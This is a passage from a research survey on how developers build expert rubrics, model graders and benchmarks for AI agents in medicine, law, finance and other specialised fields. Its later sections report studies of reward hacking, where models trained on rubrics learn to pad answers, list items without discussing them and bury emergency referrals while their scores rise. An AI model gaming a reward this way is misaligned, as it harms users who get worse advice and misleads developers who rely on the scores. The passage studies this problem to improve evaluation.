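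The evidence for rewording criteria is also mixed. Which criterion physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed, so rewriting the few most contested criteria would leave most of the disagreement in place. But the analysis compared existing criteria with each other and didn't test new wording. If all 34 were equally vague, they would differ little from each other, even though clearer wording could greatly reduce disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested rewritten instructions for classifying advice to presidents, which more than doubled the students' agreement score.

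Missing information predicted disagreement better. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.4% where the uncertainty came from medicine itself and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, but they disagree more often when each has to imagine the missing details. Two physicians might disagree about whether to send a patient with chest pain to hospital because one pictures a young athlete and the other an elderly smoker.

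In that case, adding the patient's age to the conversation might resolve the disagreement. But if the task is meant to test whether the model asks for the age, the age should be left out and the criterion should say that the model must ask. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it in every conversation would still leave many split verdicts.

### Settling a split verdict

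A majority vote suits disagreements that come from carelessness or chance. It needs an odd number of graders, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had only two. A third expert needs to grade only the cases where the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when they agree. With 1,000 cases and a disagreement rate of 22.5%, that is 225 cases, which would take 7.5 hours at two minutes each, instead of 33 hours for all 1,000. Ideally, the developer should mix in a few undisputed cases so that the expert doesn't know which are contested.

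Voting gives a 2–1 verdict the same final score as a unanimous one, and it doesn't show why anyone disagreed.

In adjudication, the graders explain their reasons, and then they or a senior colleague decide. This takes more time per case, but it can expose a missing fact, an ambiguous criterion or a mistake, and the developer can then correct the test for every later grader. The senior colleague's preferences could become the standard, however. A developer can reduce this risk by asking the adjudicator whether a verdict was wrong or only different from their own, and leaving the disagreement unresolved if it was only different.

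Reporting the split suits disagreements that remain after discussion. If three of five experts think an answer meets a criterion, the developer can award 60% of the points, or report separate scores for agreed and contested cases. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping all the verdicts, because a benchmark can then distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. An agent that scores 95% on agreed cases and 60% on contested ones probably needs different work from one that scores 85% on both. The agent's specification still needs a rule for contested cases where it has to choose, because a split score doesn't provide one.

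Dropping contested criteria produces the most consistent scores and requires no more expert time. It is reasonable when a criterion reflects one author's taste, such as a preferred spreadsheet layout. But it can remove the hardest and most important parts of a job. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about emergency referrals in 25.8% of cases, which was more than average. A developer who dropped those criteria would have a more reliable test that no longer checked whether a medical assistant sends people to hospital when it should.

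### Disagreement as professional judgement

Some disagreement is a normal part of expert work, though these methods mostly treat it as a problem. A cautious lawyer and a commercially minded one may want different versions of the same contract clause, and each may be right for a different client. Lawyers call the ability to make such choices judgement. Guha argues in *LegalBench2*, a benchmark from September 2026, that legal quality is often a matter of degree and that experts can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better.

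The benchmark covers work such as litigation, business transactions, arbitration and civil legal aid. For each task, several expert attorneys compare pairs of answers, and the benchmark keeps each attorney's preferences instead of reducing them to one correct ranking. Guha proposes using these preferences to build a separate leaderboard for each attorney. A law firm could then choose the agent whose work its own partners prefer, even if lawyers elsewhere prefer another.

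The project also aims to test whether model graders can predict which answer an expert would choose. An example on the project's website, LegalBench V2, compares two summaries of a court decision. One states the holding correctly, but only after two paragraphs of procedural history. The other states it in the first sentence and points out what limits the ruling. Nearly every litigator would choose the second, so a grader could predict this choice with little information about any particular lawyer's preferences. A harder test would use pairs on which lawyers disagree and check whether the grader can predict each lawyer's choice.

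Personal leaderboards take a lot of each expert's time. The lawyers in JudgmentBench made an average of 30 comparisons each. If one of them had judged 30 pairs from the same two agents and preferred the first agent's work 60% of the time, the margin of error would have been about 18 points either way, so the result could easily have been chance. Reducing the margin to five points would take nearly 400 comparisons. That is about 13 hours at two minutes each, or most of a lawyer's working time for ten weeks at GDPval's pace.

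Experts' preferences can also reflect mistakes rather than judgement. If a lawyer prefers a memo that relies on a repealed statute, that lawyer's personal leaderboard would reward agents for repeating the error. A developer could use a short rubric to reject memos with such errors, then ask lawyers to compare the rest.

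## Using language models to save expert hours

Few developers can afford hundreds of expert comparisons in every profession they want to cover, so many of them give part of the work to language models. A model can draft a rubric for an expert to correct, write one without an expert, derive standards from professionals' finished documents, or grade the answers.

### Editing a model's draft

The simplest method leaves an expert in charge of every rubric. A language model reads the request and any files, then proposes criteria and weights. An expert deletes the irrelevant criteria, corrects the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. PPT-Eval, a PowerPoint benchmark, used this method, and its rubrics took 1.25 hours per task.

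How much time an expert saves by editing a model's draft depends on how good the draft is. *RubricBench* compared rubrics generated by five methods with rubrics written by people. The method that recovered the most human criteria found 53.8% of them, but 68.7% of its own criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. It wrote 14.6 criteria per task on average, while most human rubrics had four to six. An editor with five criteria in mind would therefore delete about ten of the model's and add two or three. Some of those ten might be worth keeping, because sensible criteria that the human writers hadn't thought of also counted as unmatched.

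Since experts notice errors more readily than omissions, they should note the essential criteria before they open a long draft.

Models also draft better rubrics when they have relevant material. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves such material before the model starts writing. This led to fewer missed and invented criteria but sometimes more duplicates. Rubrics that looked more like human ones didn't necessarily lead to better grading, so a developer should read a rubric and also test it on real answers.

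### Rubrics that models write alone

The main experiment in *RubricBench* shows what can happen when nobody edits the draft. It used 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The researchers kept pairs that were likely to mislead a grader, for instance because the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged them. Models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric of their own, and with the human rubric. These are the results for five of the seven judges:

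| Judge | Correct with no rubric | With its own rubric | With the human rubric | Gap between rubrics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The average gap across all seven judges was about 26 points, close to the 27 in the paper's summary. Using more computing power didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when it generated 32 rubrics per request than when it generated four. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two criteria from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

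In one example, a person asked what "120000 for 30 year" would come to in savings but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric only checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a 3% rate.

This experiment doesn't measure tacit professional knowledge, because the annotators derived their criteria strictly from the request. They included some unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people, but most adults could think of those. The requests mainly involved general chat, coding and science. The gap between a model and a tax adviser could be larger or smaller than the gap in this experiment.

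The researchers also included some pairs because models had made at least two errors in reasoning about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. Newer models may have narrowed it too.

*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) found a much smaller difference for agents that use websites, software tools and code. In its method, a model reads the description of a type of task and writes a rubric by choosing five aspects of quality, weighting them and describing five levels of performance for each. Developers can reuse the rubric for every attempt at that type of task.

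Five experts rated the rubrics for 60 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's rubrics scored 4.3 for relevance, 4.2 for avoiding overlap and 4.1 for completeness, compared with 4.6, 4.4 and 4.5 for rubrics designed by experts. The model mainly missed edge cases. It sometimes left out criteria that experts had included for handling CAPTCHAs, which block automated visitors, and websites' limits on how many requests a visitor can make.

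An average rating can hide how much such an omission matters. An agent that gets stuck at every CAPTCHA could still score well on a rubric that doesn't mention them. Models also know a lot about websites and code, so the result is a weak guide to medicine or tax. A model that writes a rubric by itself can draw only on its own knowledge, as did the agents that wrote their own skills in SkillsBench.

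### Guidance that experts write once

Experts can instead write general guidance and leave models to apply it to each new question. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, did this for financial research, where new company filings often change the correct figures. Their system works as follows:

1. Experts write principles for evidence, calculations and other recurring requirements.
2. Models use the principles to write criteria for 200 common types of task, and experts remove the unsuitable or duplicate types.
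3. For each new question, an agent separates the type of task from details such as the company and period, then looks for matching criteria.
4. A writer agent looks up or calculates every expected value, using only sources published by a set date.
5. A reviewer agent, based on another developer's model, reopens the sources and repeats the calculations.
6. Ordinary code rejects rubrics that break the rules, and a person steps in if the agents can't fix the problem.

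Lee and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with expert rubrics from three public benchmarks. They counted an expert criterion as covered only if a generated criterion required the same thing with the same expected value. Three of their in-house analysts also compared the two rubrics for 45 questions, 15 from each benchmark, without knowing which rubric came from experts.

| Benchmark | Questions in coverage test | Coverage by FinAutoRubric | Coverage by best other method | Analysts' verdicts: generated / tie / expert |
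|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 50 | 60.8% | 32.5% | 32 / 4 / 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 48 | 40.7% | 32.9% | 42 / 1 / 2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 27 | 80.8% | 46.4% | 33 / 2 / 10 |

Other methods often identified the right topic but not the right value. On BigFinanceBench, one method's rubrics covered the same topics as 91.8% of the expert criteria but gave the correct value for only 24.1%. Such a rubric helps only a grader who already knows the answer, as does a criterion that requires "relevant deadlines" without naming them.

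The analysts preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 verdicts and the expert rubric in 21, with seven ties. Their preference was strongest on FrontierFinance, where the generated rubrics covered the fewest expert criteria. They objected that some expert rubrics there gave points for facts the question hadn't asked for, so low coverage wasn't always a fault.

Three of the 45 expert rubrics also contained factual errors. For example, the rubric for a question about Intel stated that revenue had fallen in two parts of the business when it had grown.

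The analysts' verdicts have some weaknesses as evidence. The analysts could tell the two rubrics apart by how each allocated points, but they couldn't tell which one the experts had written. They also disagreed about what makes a rubric good. One wanted credit for each step of a calculation, while another wanted more weight on the final result.

Expert and generated rubrics gave scores for the same answer that differed by 19 to 22 points on average, depending on the benchmark. A developer therefore can't set a pass mark with expert rubrics and apply it to scores from generated ones.

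Much of the system's advantage came from checking figures. Without the reviews, coverage on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, while removing the criteria for common task types reduced it only to 56.0%. Checking figures is slow, but it often needs little professional judgement. Both trials kept the experts' principles, so the results don't show how the system would perform without them.

*JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for questions about finding suppliers. Experts spent less than 15 working days writing 17 sets of checks, on subjects such as regulatory compliance, and reused them across 150 questions. At eight hours a day, that is less than 48 minutes per question. Experts also had to screen the questions.

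For each question, the system selects the relevant checks and a model turns them into a yes-or-no checklist. Another checklist covers the claims in the particular report, which nobody could have listed in advance. An agent checks the factual claims on the web, and a recommendation earns no points if it relies on a claim that fails.

*JADE* multiplies a score for reasoning by a score for evidence, so a report with 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for evidence gets 0.4. The AI systems in the study averaged 42.6%. In a summary for general readers, the researchers report that *JADE* matches experts' judgements more closely than existing methods do. A web search can show whether a supplier has a certificate, but a buyer still has to decide whether the certificate is enough to rely on.

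### Learning from finished work

Professionals' finished documents can reveal standards that their authors would forget to mention in an interview. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) derived rubrics from 1,723 public documents by practitioners in 57 financial occupations in China, with at least 20 documents for each occupation. A model listed the features of each document, such as its structure and use of evidence. The researchers kept the features that appeared in at least 60% of the documents, and the model turned them into criteria.

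About 65% of the criteria for a new task came from the general list for the occupation. The researchers estimate that this reuse cut the time to build a task's rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes.

To test the method, they extracted standards from other documents of the same types and checked how many of these the rubrics covered. For comparison, a model wrote rubrics from the task description alone. In 30 conventional occupations, the document-based rubrics covered 90.7% of the standards and the model's rubrics covered 89.2%. In 27 specialised occupations, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%. Real documents helped most where the work followed regulatory or in-house formats that are uncommon online. Many firms keep such documents confidential, so they may also be the hardest to collect.

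No independent practitioners checked these results. A common feature also isn't necessarily important, since a standard disclaimer might appear in every report without helping anyone. The 60% threshold would also remove advice that applies to few clients, such as how military service could extend Anna's deadline. A finished document rarely shows what its author considered and left out. An expert's corrections to an agent's draft can reveal some of those decisions, but correcting drafts takes the expert's time.

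The researchers also used the general rubrics to score work on 20 complete tasks. The professionals' documents averaged 73.7 points and the three agents' documents averaged 69.6 to 70.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agents' work may have been almost as good, or the rubrics may not have measured what made the professionals' work better.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also uses finished writing, in this case to tune how a model writes rubrics. The model writes a rubric for judging the next part of a research paper, then uses it to score the experts' real text and its own attempt. Another model repeatedly revises the rubric-writing instructions so that the experts' text scores better. On papers not used in this process, the experts' text went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above it.

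The revised rubrics made the experts win, but not necessarily for the right reasons, since the rubrics also rewarded sections that read like miniature papers, which the researchers didn't want.

### How reliable are model graders?

A reliable model grader can save more time than a model that writes rubrics, because somebody has to grade every answer. For *ProfBench*, 38 experts wrote 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. They also graded three models' answers to each task, producing 7,347 verdicts on individual criteria.

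The researchers used half of this data to test more than 40 models as graders. Given an answer and one criterion, each grader returned a verdict of "met" or "not met." The researchers measured agreement with the experts by macro-F1, the average of one score for "met" verdicts and another for "not met" verdicts. Missed cases and false alarms both lower each score, so a grader can't do well by always returning the same verdict.

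Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best grader, with 79.2 out of 100. It scored 87.3 in physics but only 70.2 in chemistry and 71.9 in finance, so a developer should test a grader again before using it in a new field. ProfBench's experts agreed with a kappa of 0.912 on a sample of 1,127 verdicts, while the physicians who applied HealthBench's general criteria reached only about 0.36. ProfBench's criteria probably left less to interpretation because experts wrote them for a particular task and specified what its answer should contain.

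A grader's mistakes matter less when they cancel out. ProfBench uses a cheaper OpenAI model as its grader, and the overall scores it gave three models were within 1.3 points of the experts' scores. A developer could use such a grader to compare models but shouldn't rely on it to catch a single dangerous omission.

Grading errors don't cancel out if the grader scores one developer's models more leniently than others. Relative to the experts' scores, GPT-4.1-nano's scores were 13.8 points more lenient for one of the three models than for another. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the difference was only one point.

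These graders date from 2025, and current ones are probably better. But a capable model can still misapply a good rubric. In one *RubricBench* case, a model judge flagged an answer for failing an essential requirement but still chose it because its explanation was better. OpenAI's grader for GDPval also agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other.

Experts can score a small set of answers. The developer includes some in the grader's instructions as examples and keeps the rest hidden to test the grader. If the grader matches 90% of the experts' verdicts on 50 hidden answers, that figure has a margin of error of about eight points. With 400 answers, the margin is three points, but experts need about 13 hours to score them at two minutes each. ProfBench used its experts' verdicts only to choose and test graders, so it doesn't show how many examples a grader needs in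 its instructions.

### Training on rubrics

Developers can also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. According to Chen and colleagues, this extends reinforcement learning to work that has no answer key. Rubrics also help when there is a key, because they can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

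Training can require far more rubrics than experts have time to write. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues have a model write each rubric from a question and a reference answer. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake or omission).

Rubrics made this way can replace expert ones only if the reference answer, or the model's own knowledge, supplies everything an expert would check. If the reference answer to Anna's question covers only the two dates she proposed, the model might still add the August 2027 deadline as a pitfall, but nothing in the reference would prompt it to. Without that criterion, an answer that omits the deadline would earn as much reward as one that includes it. Gunjal and colleagues do tell the model that the reference answer may not be exhaustive.

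Experts' reference answers may well be incomplete. Physicians' own answers to HealthBench questions scored lower than the newer models' answers, and *RubricRAG* notes that physician-written answers don't necessarily satisfy the benchmark's rubrics.

A rubric based on one answer also tends to favour that answer, so Wang and colleagues didn't use such rubrics for their main comparison between professionals and agents. These rubrics are probably safer for questions with a definite conclusion, such as a diagnosis, than for advice that depends on what the author thought to mention.

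Model-written rubrics can improve a model even when they are imperfect. Ding trained a small model on pairs of attempts in which one had scored clearly higher on AdaRubric's criteria. Its success rate on web tasks rose from 12.3% to 27.8%, compared with 21.0% when an earlier grader, Prometheus, supplied the pairs. Ding didn't train a model with expert rubrics, so these results don't show whether model-written rubrics are as good as experts'.

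A bad criterion does more damage in training than in a test. A test with the "miniature paper" fault would give some papers the wrong score, but training on the same rubric could teach a model to write that way.

### The law professors' verdict

The strongest evidence that experts are becoming less necessary comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen American law professors wrote the kinds of questions that first-year students ask about contract law, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered some of them, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that had access to the course textbook.

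The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between a colleague's answer and a model's without knowing which was which. They chose the answer they would rather give to a student, which was the model's 75.33% of the time on average. All 16 preferred the models' answers overall. They flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues'.

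Longer answers were more likely to win, but length and other features of style explained only part of the models' advantage. The professors varied much more than the models. Their colleagues flagged 1% of one professor's answers and almost 40% of another's.

Salinas and colleagues also found that another model, Llama 4 Maverick, could predict the professors' majority choice about as well as the professor who agreed most with the others. They used Llama 4 Maverick to judge newer models. All of the newer models did better than the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

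Together with the finance results, this makes a serious case for using fewer experts. Professors preferred models' answers to their colleagues', and analysts preferred models' rubrics to those written by experts. A model could also predict the experts' verdicts. The stronger models released since then would probably do better.

But the professors still wrote the questions and made the judgements that revealed the models' advantage. The researchers had no reason to trust Maverick until they had compared its judgements with the professors' votes. The professors voted on older answers, so their votes can't show how well Maverick judges newer models. Maverick ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reflect a real decline or a quirk in Maverick's judging.

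Short tutoring answers are also very different from most professional work. A student's question about contract law usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a lawyer may have to read a client's files, discover that a fact is missing and take responsibility for the advice. The study did not measure whether students learned more from the answers professors preferred.

Like the HealthBench results, the study is therefore a reason to doubt that experts' answers are good examples to copy, but a much weaker reason to stop asking experts which questions matter and whether an answer is good.

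### Which expert hours to keep

A developer can reasonably use experts at the beginning and end of the job and leave most of the work in between to models. For a new set of tax tasks, practitioners would choose the situations. Before seeing a draft, they would also write the two or three most important criteria, since two human-written criteria in RubricBench were more useful than a full rubric written by a model.

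Models would then add the routine criteria, look up the figures and check each other's sources. An expert would edit the result, looking especially for missing exceptions and for criteria that would penalise a good answer.

Models would also do most of the grading. Experts would grade a sample whenever the developer changed the grader or began testing a much stronger agent. They would also review cases where two model graders disagreed and any criterion where a wrong verdict could do serious harm.

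Suppose an expert spends an hour per task choosing the situation and writing the main criteria, then 75 minutes editing the model's draft, and a colleague reviews the result for half an hour. With another 13 hours in total to check the grader, 100 tasks would take about 290 expert hours. ResearchRubrics needed more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 tasks.

Experts would save less time on complicated work. Tasks in *ProfBench* took several times as long to write, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, so half an hour of review may not be enough.

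The hardest hours to replace are those of practitioners who know the exceptions in a specialised field. In the finance study, models working from the task description missed more standards in specialised occupations than in others, and AdaRubric missed edge cases even on websites and code. The same practitioners would have to test a model grader in their field, because an outsider might not recognise a plausible but wrong verdict.

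## How a shortage of experts limits alignment in specialised sectors

A developer who can't get practitioners who know the exceptions in a field has to manage without them. The worry is that this leaves agents less well aligned, meaning less likely to pursue what their users and the public want, in the jobs where outsiders are least able to notice. The argument has four steps:

1. Without experts, a developer can't say what an agent should do in a specialised job.
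2. The developer therefore uses a substitute, such as lay people's ratings, exam answers or criteria written by a language model.
3. Training makes the agent better at satisfying the substitute, which may not make it better at the job.
4. A test built from the same substitute shows an improvement, so nobody notices the difference.

Models can already state much of the right behaviour, so the argument's opening step is too strong. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on medical rubrics that a model had drafted produced large gains on benchmarks such as HealthBench. Training on rubrics that doctors had edited produced larger gains, so a developer without doctors would have lost only some of the improvement. The researchers then extracted general principles, and rubrics generated from these did about as well as the doctors' own on the same 7,034 questions. They could also apply the principles to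 16,872 further questions, which extended the doctors' work well beyond the rubrics they had edited.

### What developers use instead

Cost pushes even large companies towards substitutes for experts. In a project led from Meta, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to plan scientific research (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*). They could afford expert reviewers only for machine learning, and only once, after they had finished the model. For medicine and the other sciences, they relied on three language models as graders. On the machine learning plans, which both experts and language models graded, the language models' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (kappa = 0.297).

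Exams are a convenient substitute for experts in medicine because the answer key already exists. But Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MedArena* that exams cover only part of what clinicians ask about. On their website, clinicians asked their own questions and chose the better of two models' answers. About a third of the questions called for the factual recall that exam-based benchmarks test. The rest were about tasks such as choosing a treatment, explaining a condition to a patient or writing up notes.

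A multiple-choice exam also lists the right action among the options, so it can't show whether a model would have thought of it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 cases adapted from real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists. Such AI systems do very well on tests of medical knowledge, but their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The model grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it, so the true rates may be lower. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so a patient with no access to a specialist could still be better off with the AI's advice.

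### Training on a faulty rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions with model-written rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the general criteria, which cover such things as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two model judges that saw no rubric also preferred the model's answers from before this training, in about 66% and 94% of comparisons.

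The trained model wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both general criteria for the case, one of which is that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

The researchers blame the way rubrics add up points. If a model meets criterion *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and that criterion is worth *wᵢ* of the *W* points available, then

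expected score = (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …) / *W*

A given rise in *pᵢ* adds the same reward whether the criterion is easy or hard, so training favours the easy ones. If the rubric for the feverish baby has ten criteria worth one point each, an answer that meets eight of them but never mentions a doctor scores 0.8, while one that tells the parent to see a doctor now and meets three others scores 0.4.

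The researchers found the incentive before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it at all.

They then grouped related criteria and gave points only if an answer met every criterion in a group. The gain from meeting one criterion therefore depends on the chance of meeting the others. If a model meets the other two criteria in a group 90% and 20% of the time, improving on the third is worth only 18% of the group's points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the score on the general criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Shortening answers by 42% raised it only to 27.1. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the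 group's points, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. The untrained model's short, cautious answers avoided many faults but left out most of what the individual cases required.

More experts might not have prevented the fall. Physicians wrote both sets of HealthBench criteria, yet one score rose while the other fell sharply. A developer who had hired hundreds of physicians and only added up the points could still have released the worse model because its total was higher.

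In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated grader errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with either a weak or a strong model as grader, and had three leading models check the results. As training with the weak grader went on, all three rejected a growing share of the criteria it newly marked as met, rising from 39% to 65% in medicine. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or implied something it should have stated.

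With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the gaps in the rubric remained. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

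About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer could mislead. Experienced practitioners help partly by knowing which of those ways are likely. The dietitian, for example, ruled out carb cycling after seeing a model recommend it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose, because training favoured whatever the rubric covered most heavily.

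These studies mostly used small models, and language models judged the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. The effect also varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training lowered the score for appropriate answers by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers don't know why.

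### What experts thought of the trained models

Two studies asked people who knew the work, and got opposite results.

*The learner who does not learn* (2026) fine-tuned an AI tutor to score higher on PAI, an automatic measure of teaching quality, and tested it on the 30 cases with the lowest scores. PAI rose in every case, and the average went from 0.05 to 0.42. Educators had given the original responses an average of 4.46 out of 5, and they agreed that the new ones were worse. The new responses averaged 2.2 when educators complained of monotony and 3.2 otherwise. PAI was a poor guide even before the fine-tuning, since educators had rated its lowest-scoring and highest-scoring cases about equally.

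Goel and colleagues got better results by using language models in place of experts during training. One model extracted research goals from published papers, each with a ten-item rubric, and a copy of the untrained model graded the plans. Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. But on feasibility they preferred its plan only 36.4% of the time, because its plans had become more complicated.

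Much of the success may come from the papers, which already contained experts' work on what the research required. The rubrics therefore included expert knowledge that the developers didn't have to buy. The researchers also limited plans to 750 words and had the grader check them for overlooked flaws and wasted effort. To avoid overtraining, they used the version of the model from step 100, because after about 120 steps its scores from its own grader kept rising while those from a stronger model no longer kept pace.

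A developer without experts can still catch some of the resulting damage by scoring the model with a grader that was not used to train it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that a model's score on its training rubric is bound to rise, so the rise is little evidence of real improvement. When two other models judged the answers without the rubric, the gains from training with an expert-derived rubric remained.

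### Tests that miss the damage

Whether anyone notices a decline depends on what else the developer measures. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model's exam score fell only from 65.2 to 62.6 while its score on the general criteria halved. A slightly larger model's exam score hardly changed. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the model trained with the weak grader peaked on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain, which exposed the grader's weakness. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

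*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a study by researchers in Poland in which models wrote judgments for the entrance exam to a public procurement appeals board. A model grader that had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three of the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee gave the same three 8 to 37 points and failed them all for fundamental errors. Its written criteria evidently left out some of the reasons it would fail a candidate.

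A model grader's scores can also correlate well with an expert's overall but poorly on the quality that matters most. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney and a model grader scored the same patent drafts on five qualities. Their scores had a correlation of 0.717 overall, but only 0.103 for the strength of the claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. The two gave similar scores for claims on average, so the drafts may have differed too little for a correlation to appear. Even so, a developer who trained an agent to raise the model grader's score would have no good reason to expect stronger claims.

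### Where tests exist

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives an idea of how many jobs have no good test. The 29 benchmarks Mercor chose cover 208 of the 923 occupations and 924 of the 18,797 tasks (about 5%) in O\*NET, a US government database of the workforce. To measure coverage, Mercor had a language model match each benchmark prompt to the O\*NET tasks it resembled. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts if at least one of its tasks is covered.

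| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 34% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. It sells the labour of the experts who write benchmarks, so it benefits if AI companies think they need more of them. It also chose the 29 benchmarks used in the estimate, which include its own APEX, and acknowledges that an incomplete list will make coverage look too low.

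Mercor's selection rules affect healthcare in particular. Mercor wanted tests in which an agent carries out work, which excludes benchmarks like HealthBench that test a model's advice. It also left out tests that leading models have nearly mastered. Much of what nurses and surgeons do is physical, and no office agent will do it soon. The figure of 12 out of 89 is therefore weak evidence that medical AI goes untested, though it suggests that few public tests cover agents doing clinical work.

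The map doesn't show that a shortage of experts causes the gaps. Lawyers are expensive, yet the benchmarks cover many of their tasks and very few of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks, who are probably easier to hire. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a larger total wage bill. Developers seem to build tests where there is the most money to be made, so small occupations may lack tests even when their experts are available and affordable.

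### Four sectors compared

A shortage of experts has different causes in different fields. These are rough judgements:

| | Medicine | Law | Industrial work | Safety testing in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | Many doctors, few in each subspecialty | Many lawyers, few for each jurisdiction and kind of case | Few for each plant or type of equipment | Very few |
| Price of their time | High | High | Moderate to high | Unclear |
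| Confidentiality | Patient records | Client files | Trade secrets | Answers may themselves be dangerous |
| Variation between jurisdictions | Moderate | Very high | Moderate, with large differences between sites | Small for the science, larger for the law |
| Checking outcomes without an expert | Sometimes, often late | Rarely | Often for routine work, not for rare accidents | Not safely |

In medicine, even a large group of doctors can include only a few from each subspecialty. The 357 clinicians who used MedArena came from 106 subspecialties, an average of three or four each. Privacy is another obstacle. MedArena asked clinicians not to enter identifiable patient information, and doctors rewrote real cases for NOHARM to conceal patients' identities. Outcomes are hard to use as a check because patients may recover despite bad advice or die despite good advice.

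Legal expertise doesn't transfer well between jurisdictions. One task that Yang and colleagues gave to lawyers was to explain how a company can ratify incorporation documents under Delaware law when nobody properly approved them. An excellent Polish company lawyer couldn't grade it without a lot of research. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks with 12,337 expert-written criteria, includes adapting to the jurisdiction among its eight general standards. That standard reminds graders to check which law applies, but grading still requires someone who knows that law.

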